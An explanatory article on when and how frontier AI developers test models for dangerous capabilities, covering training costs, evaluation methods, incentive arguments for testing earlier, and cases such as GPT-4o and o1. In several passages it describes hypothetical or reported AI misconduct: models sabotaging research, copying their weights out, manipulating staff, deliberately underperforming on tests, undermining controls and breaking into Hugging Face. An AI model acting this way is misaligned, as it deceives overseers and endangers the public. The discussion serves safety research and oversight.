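# Testing frontier AI models during training rather than only before release

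## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and test them for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Most of this testing has taken place shortly before a model's public release, so it is called *pre-deployment testing*. Some critics want companies to test earlier, while the model is still in training. How companies build a model, and the order in which they spend money on it, determine what an earlier test could examine and what its results could still change.

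What counts as a frontier model changes as models improve, so lawmakers have defined the term by the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the legal threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in the European Union and ten times as many, 10²⁶, in California and New York.

### From plan to product

Planning starts with computing power, which a company has to secure long before it knows exactly which model will use it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion of capital up front. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a securities filing of November 2026, expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of that total to be spent before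 the end of 2030. Researchers use part of the computing power to train small models and find out which data and methods work. They use the results to draw *scaling laws*, curves that relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and to choose the size and design of the final run.

The *training run* is a continuous computation on thousands of chips that can last for months. It begins with *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers, the *weights*, to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model is a text predictor with broad knowledge but little use as an assistant. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, partly so they can resume after a hardware failure. Each copy, or *checkpoint*, is a working model that somebody could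 test.

*Post-training* turns the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests.

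A company's own staff usually get the model before the public does, and this *internal deployment* can involve substantial work. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 went on sale in November 2026, it had helped engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

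Towards the end the company tests the near-final model and decides what to do with it. Besides releasing or withholding the model, it can limit who has access or add safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic did not make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It explained the decision in the model's *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. For version 5.2, Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations that want Claude Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply through a verification programme.

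Development continues after release. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos between June and November 2026. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It also updates a report when it has reason to think the risk assessment no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or after further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities. Governments can also intervene after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

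### Where a check could intervene, and the money spent by then

Estimates of the cost of a single run differ widely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date and puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates behind the chart include only each run's share of the hardware cost, plus energy. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, gave a much higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training a frontier model, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a Chinese business news item. His figure is an outsider's, has no breakdown, and may well include more than the final run.

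That distinction matters because the final run accounts for a small part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, with final runs accounting for 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures exclude salaries. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model.

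All these sums have been rising fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers the whole company, so it isn't the cost of one model.

The table follows a model through development and sets what a safety check could still change against what the company has spent.

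| Moment of the check | What it could change | What the company has spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final run | Whether to start, the size of the run, the training data, the security of the servers | Experiments, synthetic data and staff time, plus long-term commitments for chips and data centres |
| During pretraining | Whether to pause or end the run, what remains in the data, security | The same, plus a share of the run that grows every day |
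| During post-training | Which tasks the model practises, which requests it learns to refuse, when to stop | All of pretraining and part of post-training |
| Before internal deployment | Which staff and systems get access, and under what monitoring | Pretraining and usually most of post-training |
| Before public release | Whether to release, delay, restrict to vetted users, add safeguards or withhold | The whole run and the final tests |
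| After release | Whether to withdraw, restrict or retrain the model | All of the above and the cost of serving customers, with revenue now coming in |

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate dollar figures for the rows between the start and end of the run. If a check stops a model, the company does not lose everything in the right-hand column. It can use the chips and data centres for other work and apply what it learned from the experiments to its next attempt. The computation already used on the halted run is harder to recover, although the company may be able to resume later from a checkpoint.

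The *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows how a check before the final training run might work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted it as a template policy for developers who are not yet at the frontier. Once a developer's models come close enough to the frontier, the developer must write a *safety case* before it scales up a leading model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The developer would use test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour to argue that the next round of training will not produce a dangerous ability for which it lacks protections. A third party must approve the argument, and the developer may not train beyond what the approved case allows.

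The template also requires developers to repeat the full set of tests for any model with at least four times the *effective compute* of the last one tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the raw computation and its new methods get twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. The six-month rule exists because better post-training can make a model more capable without a new pretraining run.

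Developers can also test a model before widespread internal use, which METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) treats as the minimum. OpenAI makes continued development, internal use and release depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. However, its framework covers internally deployed models only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

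### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes. Some of these are question sets, such as ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures. According to reference scores that METR collected, human experts got 79% right on the multiple-choice version, and o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 73.1%.

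Other tests involve people. In one design from the template, technically trained non-experts carry out safe tasks that need skills similar to those for making a chemical or biological weapon, and the evaluators compare their performance with and without the model's help. The difference is an estimate of *CBRN uplift*, which is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even an impressive answer from the model does not count as uplift if the person could have found the same information with a search engine.

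A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are arranged in tiers. A model reaches the second tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area. A *safety framework* is the published policy that links such thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Examples are OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

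Deciding from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate a possible crossing. A score below that level can help rule out a crossing, but a score above it does not establish one. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as probing by human experts and more expensive outside tests. Where it could not rule out a crossing, it has in some cases treated the model as having crossed.

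The weak point in this reasoning is the low score, which may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show all it can do. METR sets the standard at the effort that a malicious actor with full access to the weights and code might make. Testers might train the model further on the task, even a harmful one, look for the best prompts, connect the model to useful tools, or have several copies work together. Smaller choices also affect the score. The 73.1% for o1-preview came from sampling 32 answers to each question and taking the consensus, which often gives a better score than a single try.

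No team can try every elicitation technique, and better ones may appear after the test, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Testing with and without safeguards

*Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a model. They include refusal training, input and output filters, user monitoring, and security against theft. They also make a model's abilities harder to measure, since a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a pathogen test whatever its ability. Evaluators therefore also test a version with the refusals and filters removed, or one that never had them. The result indicates whether the model has reached a capability threshold, and what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards.

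Testing with the safeguards in place shows how much of that ability a user of the actual product can reach. Some of this testing is adversarial, with testers looking for wordings and tricks that get past the safeguards.

The two results can differ widely, as they did for Claude. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, scored about as well as Mythos 5 where Fable 5's safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) did not trigger. Where they did, Fable 5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Testing only Fable 5 on subjects that triggered the classifiers would have underrated the underlying model.

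Different safeguards also have to be ready at different times. Filters on a company's servers don't stop a thief who runs the weights elsewhere. For chemical and biological weapons, METR's template therefore requires protection against theft before the developer trains a model that reaches the threshold, but requires robust refusals and filters only before outsiders get access.

### Who tests and who decides

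Company teams have the earliest access and do much of the testing, but outside evaluators also contribute. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that METR had tested its latest models and produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for the next version again included a METR report on the model's capabilities. Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, have also tested models before release. Outsiders generally depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and the developer decides which version they see and for how long.

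The company normally decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and may draw on independent experts' opinions. OpenAI then documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the European Union.

METR's template gives outsiders more power than OpenAI does. A company committee and an independent organisation both review the test report and determine which dangerous capabilities they can rule out. OpenAI may ask outside experts for advice but can go ahead without it, whereas a developer that adopted the template could not scale up its leading model until the independent organisation agreed.

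## The argument from incentives

The company that paid for a model normally also decides whether to release it. Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2025 that the end of training is a poor time for the main safety check.

Barnes would put the most important check before the training run starts. The company would estimate how far its best existing models are from each capability threshold and work out which safeguards it will have ready by what date. It would then decide whether to begin the next run and how big a step up it could safely take. Partway through the run, it would test whether the model's abilities were growing as predicted and whether any threshold was close. A company that skips both checks may end up with a model well over the thresholds and none of the safeguards in place.

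Once a model has been trained, the company has already spent an enormous amount of money on it, and, in Barnes's words, "it is hard to not use that". Barnes expected the temptation to be especially strong inside the company, where researchers are curious and want the new model for their own projects. Wiblin added that investors and the market also create pressure to use it. Wiblin thought a company that lacked the safeguards its own assessment called for was unlikely to delete the model and train it again a year later. It would keep the weights, and the public would not know about the risk. Wiblin had in mind runs costing around $100 million, well below the cost of the most expensive runs of 2026.

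Some AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same pressure. They said that companies spending heavily on research face existential pressure to deploy products, and some thought that no developer could withhold a capability while competitors sold theirs. Others could imagine a company selling a restricted or slimmed-down version and keeping its best model in-house. These are opinions about what companies would do, and the latter scenario suggests that a company can earn back its spending without releasing the full model.

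The claim that a check made after the company has spent the training money leans towards approval is the *incentive argument*.

### Harm before release

In the interview, Barnes mixed the incentive argument with the *pre-release harm argument*, which is that a model can cause harm before the public has access to it. This second argument would hold even if every company judged its models without bias.

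Korzekwa (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Korzekwa argued that an advanced AI system could start to seek influence outside its test environment while developers were still building it, for example by exploiting a hardware flaw or manipulating a member of staff. Many proposals for regulating AI had copied the practice of inspecting products before they go on sale. That practice makes sense for cars because a faulty brake line is not much of a danger to the public until the car is on the road.

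In its January 2025 essay, METR described three ways in which an unreleased model could endanger the public. A thief could steal the weights and use them for harm. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, and METR thought such a model might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or win over human supporters. Testing shortly before release does little to reduce these risks if staff have already been using the model for months.

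The argument has gained force as companies have come to rely on their own unreleased models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. Safeguards on internal systems can be weaker than those on the public product. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said companies had in many cases not deployed safeguards internally. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for developers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test, Hobbhahn wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals would do damage during training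 or internal tests (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

The argument from incentives and the argument from harm before release call for different remedies. An independent regulator with power over releases would largely address the incentive problem, because the company that had paid for the model would no longer make the decision, but the regulator could do nothing about a copy stolen two months earlier. Excellent security and close monitoring of internal use would prevent much of the harm before release, but the company would still be under pressure to approve the product. Testing during training can help with both problems. It has to happen before the model develops a dangerous ability if it is to prevent harm before release, and before the company has spent most of the money if it is to reduce the pressure to approve.

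### Why an unbiased company would still approve

The incentive argument doesn't assume that companies commit the *sunk-cost fallacy*, although it can sound that way and they may well do so. People commit this fallacy when they continue a bad project because they have already spent so much on it, even though nothing they do now will bring the money back.

Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and that releasing the model would earn $3 billion. The cost is realistic: the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a projection that the computing for the most expensive run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The earnings are only for illustration. Let D be the loss that the company itself expects from releasing the model, for example from lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its name. At any moment, a company that cares only about profit goes ahead if the earnings still to come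 exceed the costs still to come:

D < $3 billion − the part of the run it has not yet paid for

| Share of the run already paid for | Still to pay | The company goes ahead if D is under | Decision if D is $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $2 billion | Does not start |
| A quarter | $0.75 billion | $2.25 billion | Stops |
| Three quarters | $0.25 billion | $2.75 billion | Continues |
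| All | Nothing | $3 billion | Releases |

If D is $2.5 billion, the company would not start the run, because it would expect to lose $0.5 billion overall. But suppose it learns D only after finishing the run. It would then expect to lose $1 billion overall by withholding the model but only $0.5 billion by releasing it, so it releases a model it would never have chosen to train. The company is right to ignore the money it has already spent, but doing so makes it willing to accept a larger expected loss from release than it would have accepted before training.

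The company will stop only if a test reveals the danger before the halfway point in its spending, when it still has more than $0.5 billion left to pay. If the test comes after a quarter of the spending, stopping costs the company $0.25 billion, half of what it would lose by finishing and releasing. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to test early. Barnes made a related point about training in several medium-sized steps, which also teaches researchers how to use their computing power efficiently.

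The example gives the company only two choices at the end, but a real company could also add safeguards or restrict access, each of which can reduce D but loses some revenue. The example also assumes that an unreleased model earns nothing. If the company could earn $1 billion by using the finished model only in-house, public release would add $2 billion, and the company would release the model only if D was below that. Otherwise, it would use a dangerous model internally, which is what Barnes feared most.

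The example also assumes that stopping a run saves the money not yet spent on it. For a company that has already bought its chips, this is true only if it has other valuable work for them. Otherwise, stopping saves little more than electricity, and the company's position is nearly the same at the start of the run as at the end. Even a check before the final run comes after a great deal of spending on experiments and data.

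A more serious simplification is that D stays constant and the company can learn its value at any time. Early in training, an estimate of D would be rough at best. The example shows how a company would respond to a warning, but whether testing a half-trained model can provide a reliable one is a separate, empirical question.

### Bias, rivals and harm to other people

Real managers may also be reluctant to write off what they have spent. Suppose they treat abandoning a model as an extra loss equal to a fifth of the money already spent. Before the run, this changes nothing. After a quarter of the spending, it raises the highest D the company would accept from $2.25 billion to $2.3 billion, and after the whole run, from $3 billion to $3.2 billion. If D were $3.1 billion, the company would release the finished model even though withholding it would be better for the company itself.

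The best evidence that companies behave in this way comes from drug development, where they decide after each phase of clinical trials whether to continue. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) compares the planned and actual end dates of each phase in more than 10,000 trial projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. Companies were more likely to continue after a longer unexpected delay, even though a delay uses up time and money without making the drug any better. They normally terminated 31% of projects after a phase, but when the delay was longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the figure was 4 percentage points lower.

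Guenzel and Liu found no correlation between the delays and independent measures of project quality, the amount of experimenting on doses, or expected sales, which suggests that the delayed drugs were not simply more promising. The effect was about the same size when they looked only at delays that arose because the hospitals and clinics running the trials had become busier, which has little to do with a drug's merits. It was twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge at the beginning and end of the phase, and it was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. In an earlier draft, Guenzel and Liu (2023) found the same tendency after exchange rates unexpectedly raised costs, which is closer to the overspending in the AI example.

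This is good evidence of reluctance to abandon a project, but weaker evidence that the reluctance endangers the public. Drugs that reached the market because of this reluctance had only modestly more reports of harm to patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those drugs also needed a regulator's approval, whereas in most cases an AI company makes the final decision on its own.

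Rivals add to the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises earlier formal work in which the value of being first weakens the incentive to be safe, and dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from a laboratory game. Participants tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices.

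However, rivalry does not favour an early check over a late one. Suppose that a company without a new model would lose $0.5 billion of its existing business to a competitor. It would lose that money whether it never started the training run or withheld the finished model. The acceptable D therefore rises by $0.5 billion at every stage, to $2.5 billion at the start and $3.5 billion at the end. This makes approval more likely at each stage, but the gap between the first and last decisions is still $1 billion.

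Firms may race into danger even when they have no sunk costs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-maximising firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, with no direct cost of development. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader has a reason to pause until safety catches up, even if nobody requires it to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

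In that model, the firms respond only to their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society. Korzekwa thought that the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall almost entirely on people other than the developer. Suppose that the company in the worked example bears a quarter of the total harm. Its limit of $2 billion at the start then corresponds to total harm of $8 billion, and its limit of $3 billion at the end to $12 billion. The range of harms that the company would accept only because it learned of them late widens from $1 billion to $4 billion.

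If the company bears a much smaller share of the harm, the timing of its check stops mattering. At a 1% share, a disaster costing $100 billion gives a D of $1 billion, and the company would both start the run and release the model. Moving a company's own check earlier may therefore do little about the catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers unless its managers, a court or a regulator make it count the harm to others.

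### The price of a late warning

Testing late also makes safeguards more expensive, even for a company that intends to add them. Suppose the safeguards take four months to build, training has five months left, and each month's delay in releasing the model costs $200 million. If a test gives a warning now, engineers can finish the safeguards a month before training ends, without delaying the release. If the warning comes when training ends, the company has to wait four months and loses $800 million. A warning with two months of training left would delay the release by two months and cost $400 million.

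If the warning comes late, the company may decide not to delay the release to add safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would reduce D from $2.5 billion to $1.9 billion. Waiting for them would cost $0.8 billion and avoid only $0.6 billion in losses, so the company releases the model without them. An early warning would let it add the same safeguards for no more than the cost of building them.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. If the safeguards cost $50 million to build and turn out to be unnecessary, the company wastes that amount, but a correct warning saves it sixteen times as much. This company would come out slightly ahead even if fifteen in sixteen warnings were false, provided that it would otherwise have waited for the safeguards. The calculation also assumes that engineers can build them before the final model exists. That is realistic for security against theft and much of the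 monitoring, but refusal training and filters probably need more work once the model is finished.

In May 2024, Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told 80,000 Hours that the company had to run its dangerous-capability tests partway through the training of Claude 3, and that its plans for the run depended on the results. The tests looked for abilities well short of the dangerous ones, to leave a buffer in which the company could prepare safeguards or stop. That way it would never train the dangerous model and then have to decide whether to delete it. Joseph said a buffer equal to a week of training would be "really scary". The safety teams' deadline was the arrival of a capability rather than a date, and someone from those teams asked Joseph about once a week when to expect it.

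Joseph thought that a rule against releasing a model without the required safeguards made good use of commercial pressure, because safety staff then had to deliver results just as product staff did. This is plausible, and the delay example shows how much such a company would pay to have its safeguards ready. But the company could also avoid the delay if the test did not find the capability. Wiblin pointed out that testers can largely choose how much effort to put into elicitation, and Joseph named weak elicitation as a main reservation about Anthropic's policy. If a model did set off a warning, the company could also conclude that the test was badly designed and ask the board to approve a better one. That conclusion would sometimes be correct, but a company under pressure would tend to reach it even when it was wrong.

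Wiblin also asked what would happen if nobody knew how to build the required safeguards, such as security that could withstand a determined state. The company would then have to choose between a long pause and a weaker policy, while its competitors moved ahead. Joseph replied that the company should pause and put all its efforts into safety and security, and that "people don't need to follow incentives".

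The worked example suggests how much depends on that reply. A company that cares only about profit has no reason to promise in advance that it will withhold a model with a D of $2.5 billion, because it can foresee that releasing the model, once it exists, will be cheaper than withholding it. A promise to withhold makes sense if it wins the trust of customers or regulators, or if the people in charge care about more than the company's losses, and it will probably last only as long as those reasons do.

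### Objections

Customers receive the final model, which may differ in important ways from an early checkpoint, so a good result halfway through training can't justify release. METR accepts this and regards pre-deployment tests as necessary but insufficient. Barnes wanted the earlier checks to inform decisions about whether to continue the run and which safeguards to prepare. The risks of theft and internal misuse also depend on the model without its safeguards, rather than the version released to customers.

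The final model may also be the hardest to test reliably. Barnes worried that a model that reasons at length before answering might recognise a dangerous-capability test from descriptions in its training data and deliberately do badly. Evaluators would then see the same low score from a harmless model and a dangerous one. Joseph hoped, without being certain, that weaker models would try to deceive their testers and fail, which would warn developers before they trained one that could succeed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. A test of the final checkpoint gives no information about those procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

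The worked example already accounts for any restraint from reputation and the courts, because D includes lost customers and lawsuits. Stricter liability would raise D and stop more of the dangerous models at every stage, but it would not close the gap between the first decision and the last, which comes from the cost of the run. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Wiblin doubted that the threat of a lawsuit would mean much in a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

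Market pressure may work better for ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a formal model in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider earns a return on its safety spending. Competition among those businesses generally increases that spending. This mechanism depends on the harm affecting the customer. A business that uses a model for customer service will notice if the model insults people, but it has much less reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen.

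Reputation also depends on outsiders being able to find out what a company has done. After release, users can try a model and contradict its system card. Wiblin pointed out that companies did not share the assessments they made before training, so nobody outside could tell whether they were careful or "completely slapdash". This is a real weakness in the case for early checks. Testing earlier makes a bad result easier to accept, but the company running the tests would still have a stake in the result, and fewer people would be watching.

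Barnes therefore wanted outsiders to take part, and suggested two ways they could do so without running every experiment. A company could write up its tests and go through them with an outside reviewer, who would ask for more work where the evidence was weak. Or an outside evaluator could join the company's testing team and watch for poor or manipulated tests. Barnes did not think METR's own work up to then had provided meaningful oversight. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no formal authority to alert anyone if it found something alarming.

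Companies have since moved towards the second arrangement. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's during training, testing and deployment. In November, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them, and whether models undermine those controls during internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

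Such access makes it harder for a company to test half-heartedly without anyone noticing. It does not give evaluators a say in the company's decisions, and Apollo warned that the arrangement might achieve little if their findings have little influence on those decisions. Outside evaluators also have their own incentive problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported questions about the field's independence.

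Barnes made the strongest objection to pre-deployment testing. If a company offers a model through its own servers and doesn't publish the weights, it can withdraw the model later. In the meantime, outside experts can use it, discover dangerous abilities and raise the alarm before the company builds something stronger. If the company delays release but keeps developing, outsiders don't get that chance, and its models move further ahead of anything they have examined. Barnes called this argument "a bit of a hot take", but thought that pre-deployment tests could do harm in this way.

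*Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand the technology and respond, and concentrates power in a few companies. Delay also keeps useful tools from people outside those companies, including safety researchers. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, because a firm that breaks with a policy of restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. However, this part of their model assumes that a hidden capability creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which METR and Hobbhahn reject.

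The value of being able to reverse a release depends on the harm. Withdrawing a model prevents further misuse, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied or undo a cyberattack. The company is also under pressure to keep the model available, just as it was to release it, because it has paid for the training run and customers are now paying for the model. Releasing the model first to selected researchers, officials and businesses would bring some of the benefits of scrutiny with less exposure. None of this weakens the case for checks before or during training, and METR's view of reversibility strengthens it. A company can end the risk from selling a model or using it internally by stopping that use, but once the model is trained, its weights remain worth stealing even if the company never runs them again.

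## What is known about testing time and release pressure

If the incentive argument is right, a company will be reluctant to delay a launch because of a safety test, and will rarely withhold a finished model. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they don't know what a company's managers would have decided before the training run. But journalists, evaluators and the companies have reported how long some tests lasted and which models the companies delayed or restricted.

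### Launch dates at OpenAI

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and that employees had complained. The article relied on three unnamed people, one of whom objected that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

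OpenAI confirmed the main facts. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

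The fallback reduced OpenAI's incentive to approve the new version, because rejecting it would have lost the company only the difference in value between the two models. A company that must either release a model or shelve it would lose far more. The party also looks less reckless if some version was going to launch either way. Even so, the launch date determined how long the test lasted, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. It is unknown whether a longer test would have found anything, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

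The single week also leaves out some earlier testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes more than 100 outside *red-teamers*, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Starting in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, they had access to snapshots of the model from different stages of training. They were still testing in late June, about six weeks after the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report, which drew on eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. The report compared GPT-4, which had six months of testing, with o3, a new reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts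 safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports OpenAI's defence that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of near-final models.

Published evaluations support this account only in part. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the access periods that companies and evaluators have stated. Chen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The paper lists METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini as lasting three weeks by METR's account and 15 days by OpenAI's. Other testers may have had less time. Short tests also happened before 2025. METR had access to o1-preview for only six days in September 2024, a few months after the hurried week of testing for GPT-4o.

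The six-month figure for GPT-4 is harder to check because OpenAI did not state how long each outside expert had access, though it began recruiting them about seven months before launch. Testing time seems to have fallen a great deal since GPT-4, but most of the fall had probably happened by mid-2024, and GPT-4 is the only model in the comparison with a long testing period.

### Dangerous-capability tests on an earlier version of o1

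OpenAI launched the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. The o1 system card (2024), published the same day, gave results for "o1" and noted only that figures for the version in use might vary slightly. Readers noticed that o1 did worse on some tests than o1-preview, the model it replaced. An OpenAI engineer who posts online as Roon explained that the company had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. Roon wrote that the company used the earlier checkpoint because progress was so rapid that staff had to write more system cards. Roon added that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities.

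In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz argued that this defeated the purpose of the card. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

On 19 December, OpenAI amended its card (2024) to say that it had run the dangerous-capability evaluations and external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint, and the tests of refusals and resistance to trickery on the released model. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the dangerous-capability scores came from an older version, but wrong that the refusal scores did too. OpenAI thought the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the later post-training had only improved formatting and instruction-following.

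That reasoning is weaker than it sounds. When METR tested o1, it estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model did not use its tools correctly. A model that follows instructions better could succeed at many of those tasks without knowing anything new. The stakes were probably low in this case, because OpenAI had rated o1 no higher than "medium" on any risk and its policy allowed release at that level. Even Mowshowitz would have been surprised if the true level was "high". The same shortcut would matter more for a model close to a threshold.

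OpenAI became more open about testing versions other than the one it launched. Its *o3-mini system card* distinguishes the near-final checkpoint from the launched one and lists the tests that used the earlier version. Most tests used the final model. The o1 case weakens one objection to testing during training, which is that an early checkpoint may differ from what customers receive. Tests shortly before release can also use a version that differs from the launched one, and customers may not learn of it. By 17 December OpenAI had launched another version of o1, which the o1 system card did not cover.

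### How long outside evaluators get

More is public about how long outside evaluators had to test models than about how long the companies' own teams had. The table shows the testing periods Chen found for models released between February 2025 and April 2026. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Stated time |
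|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
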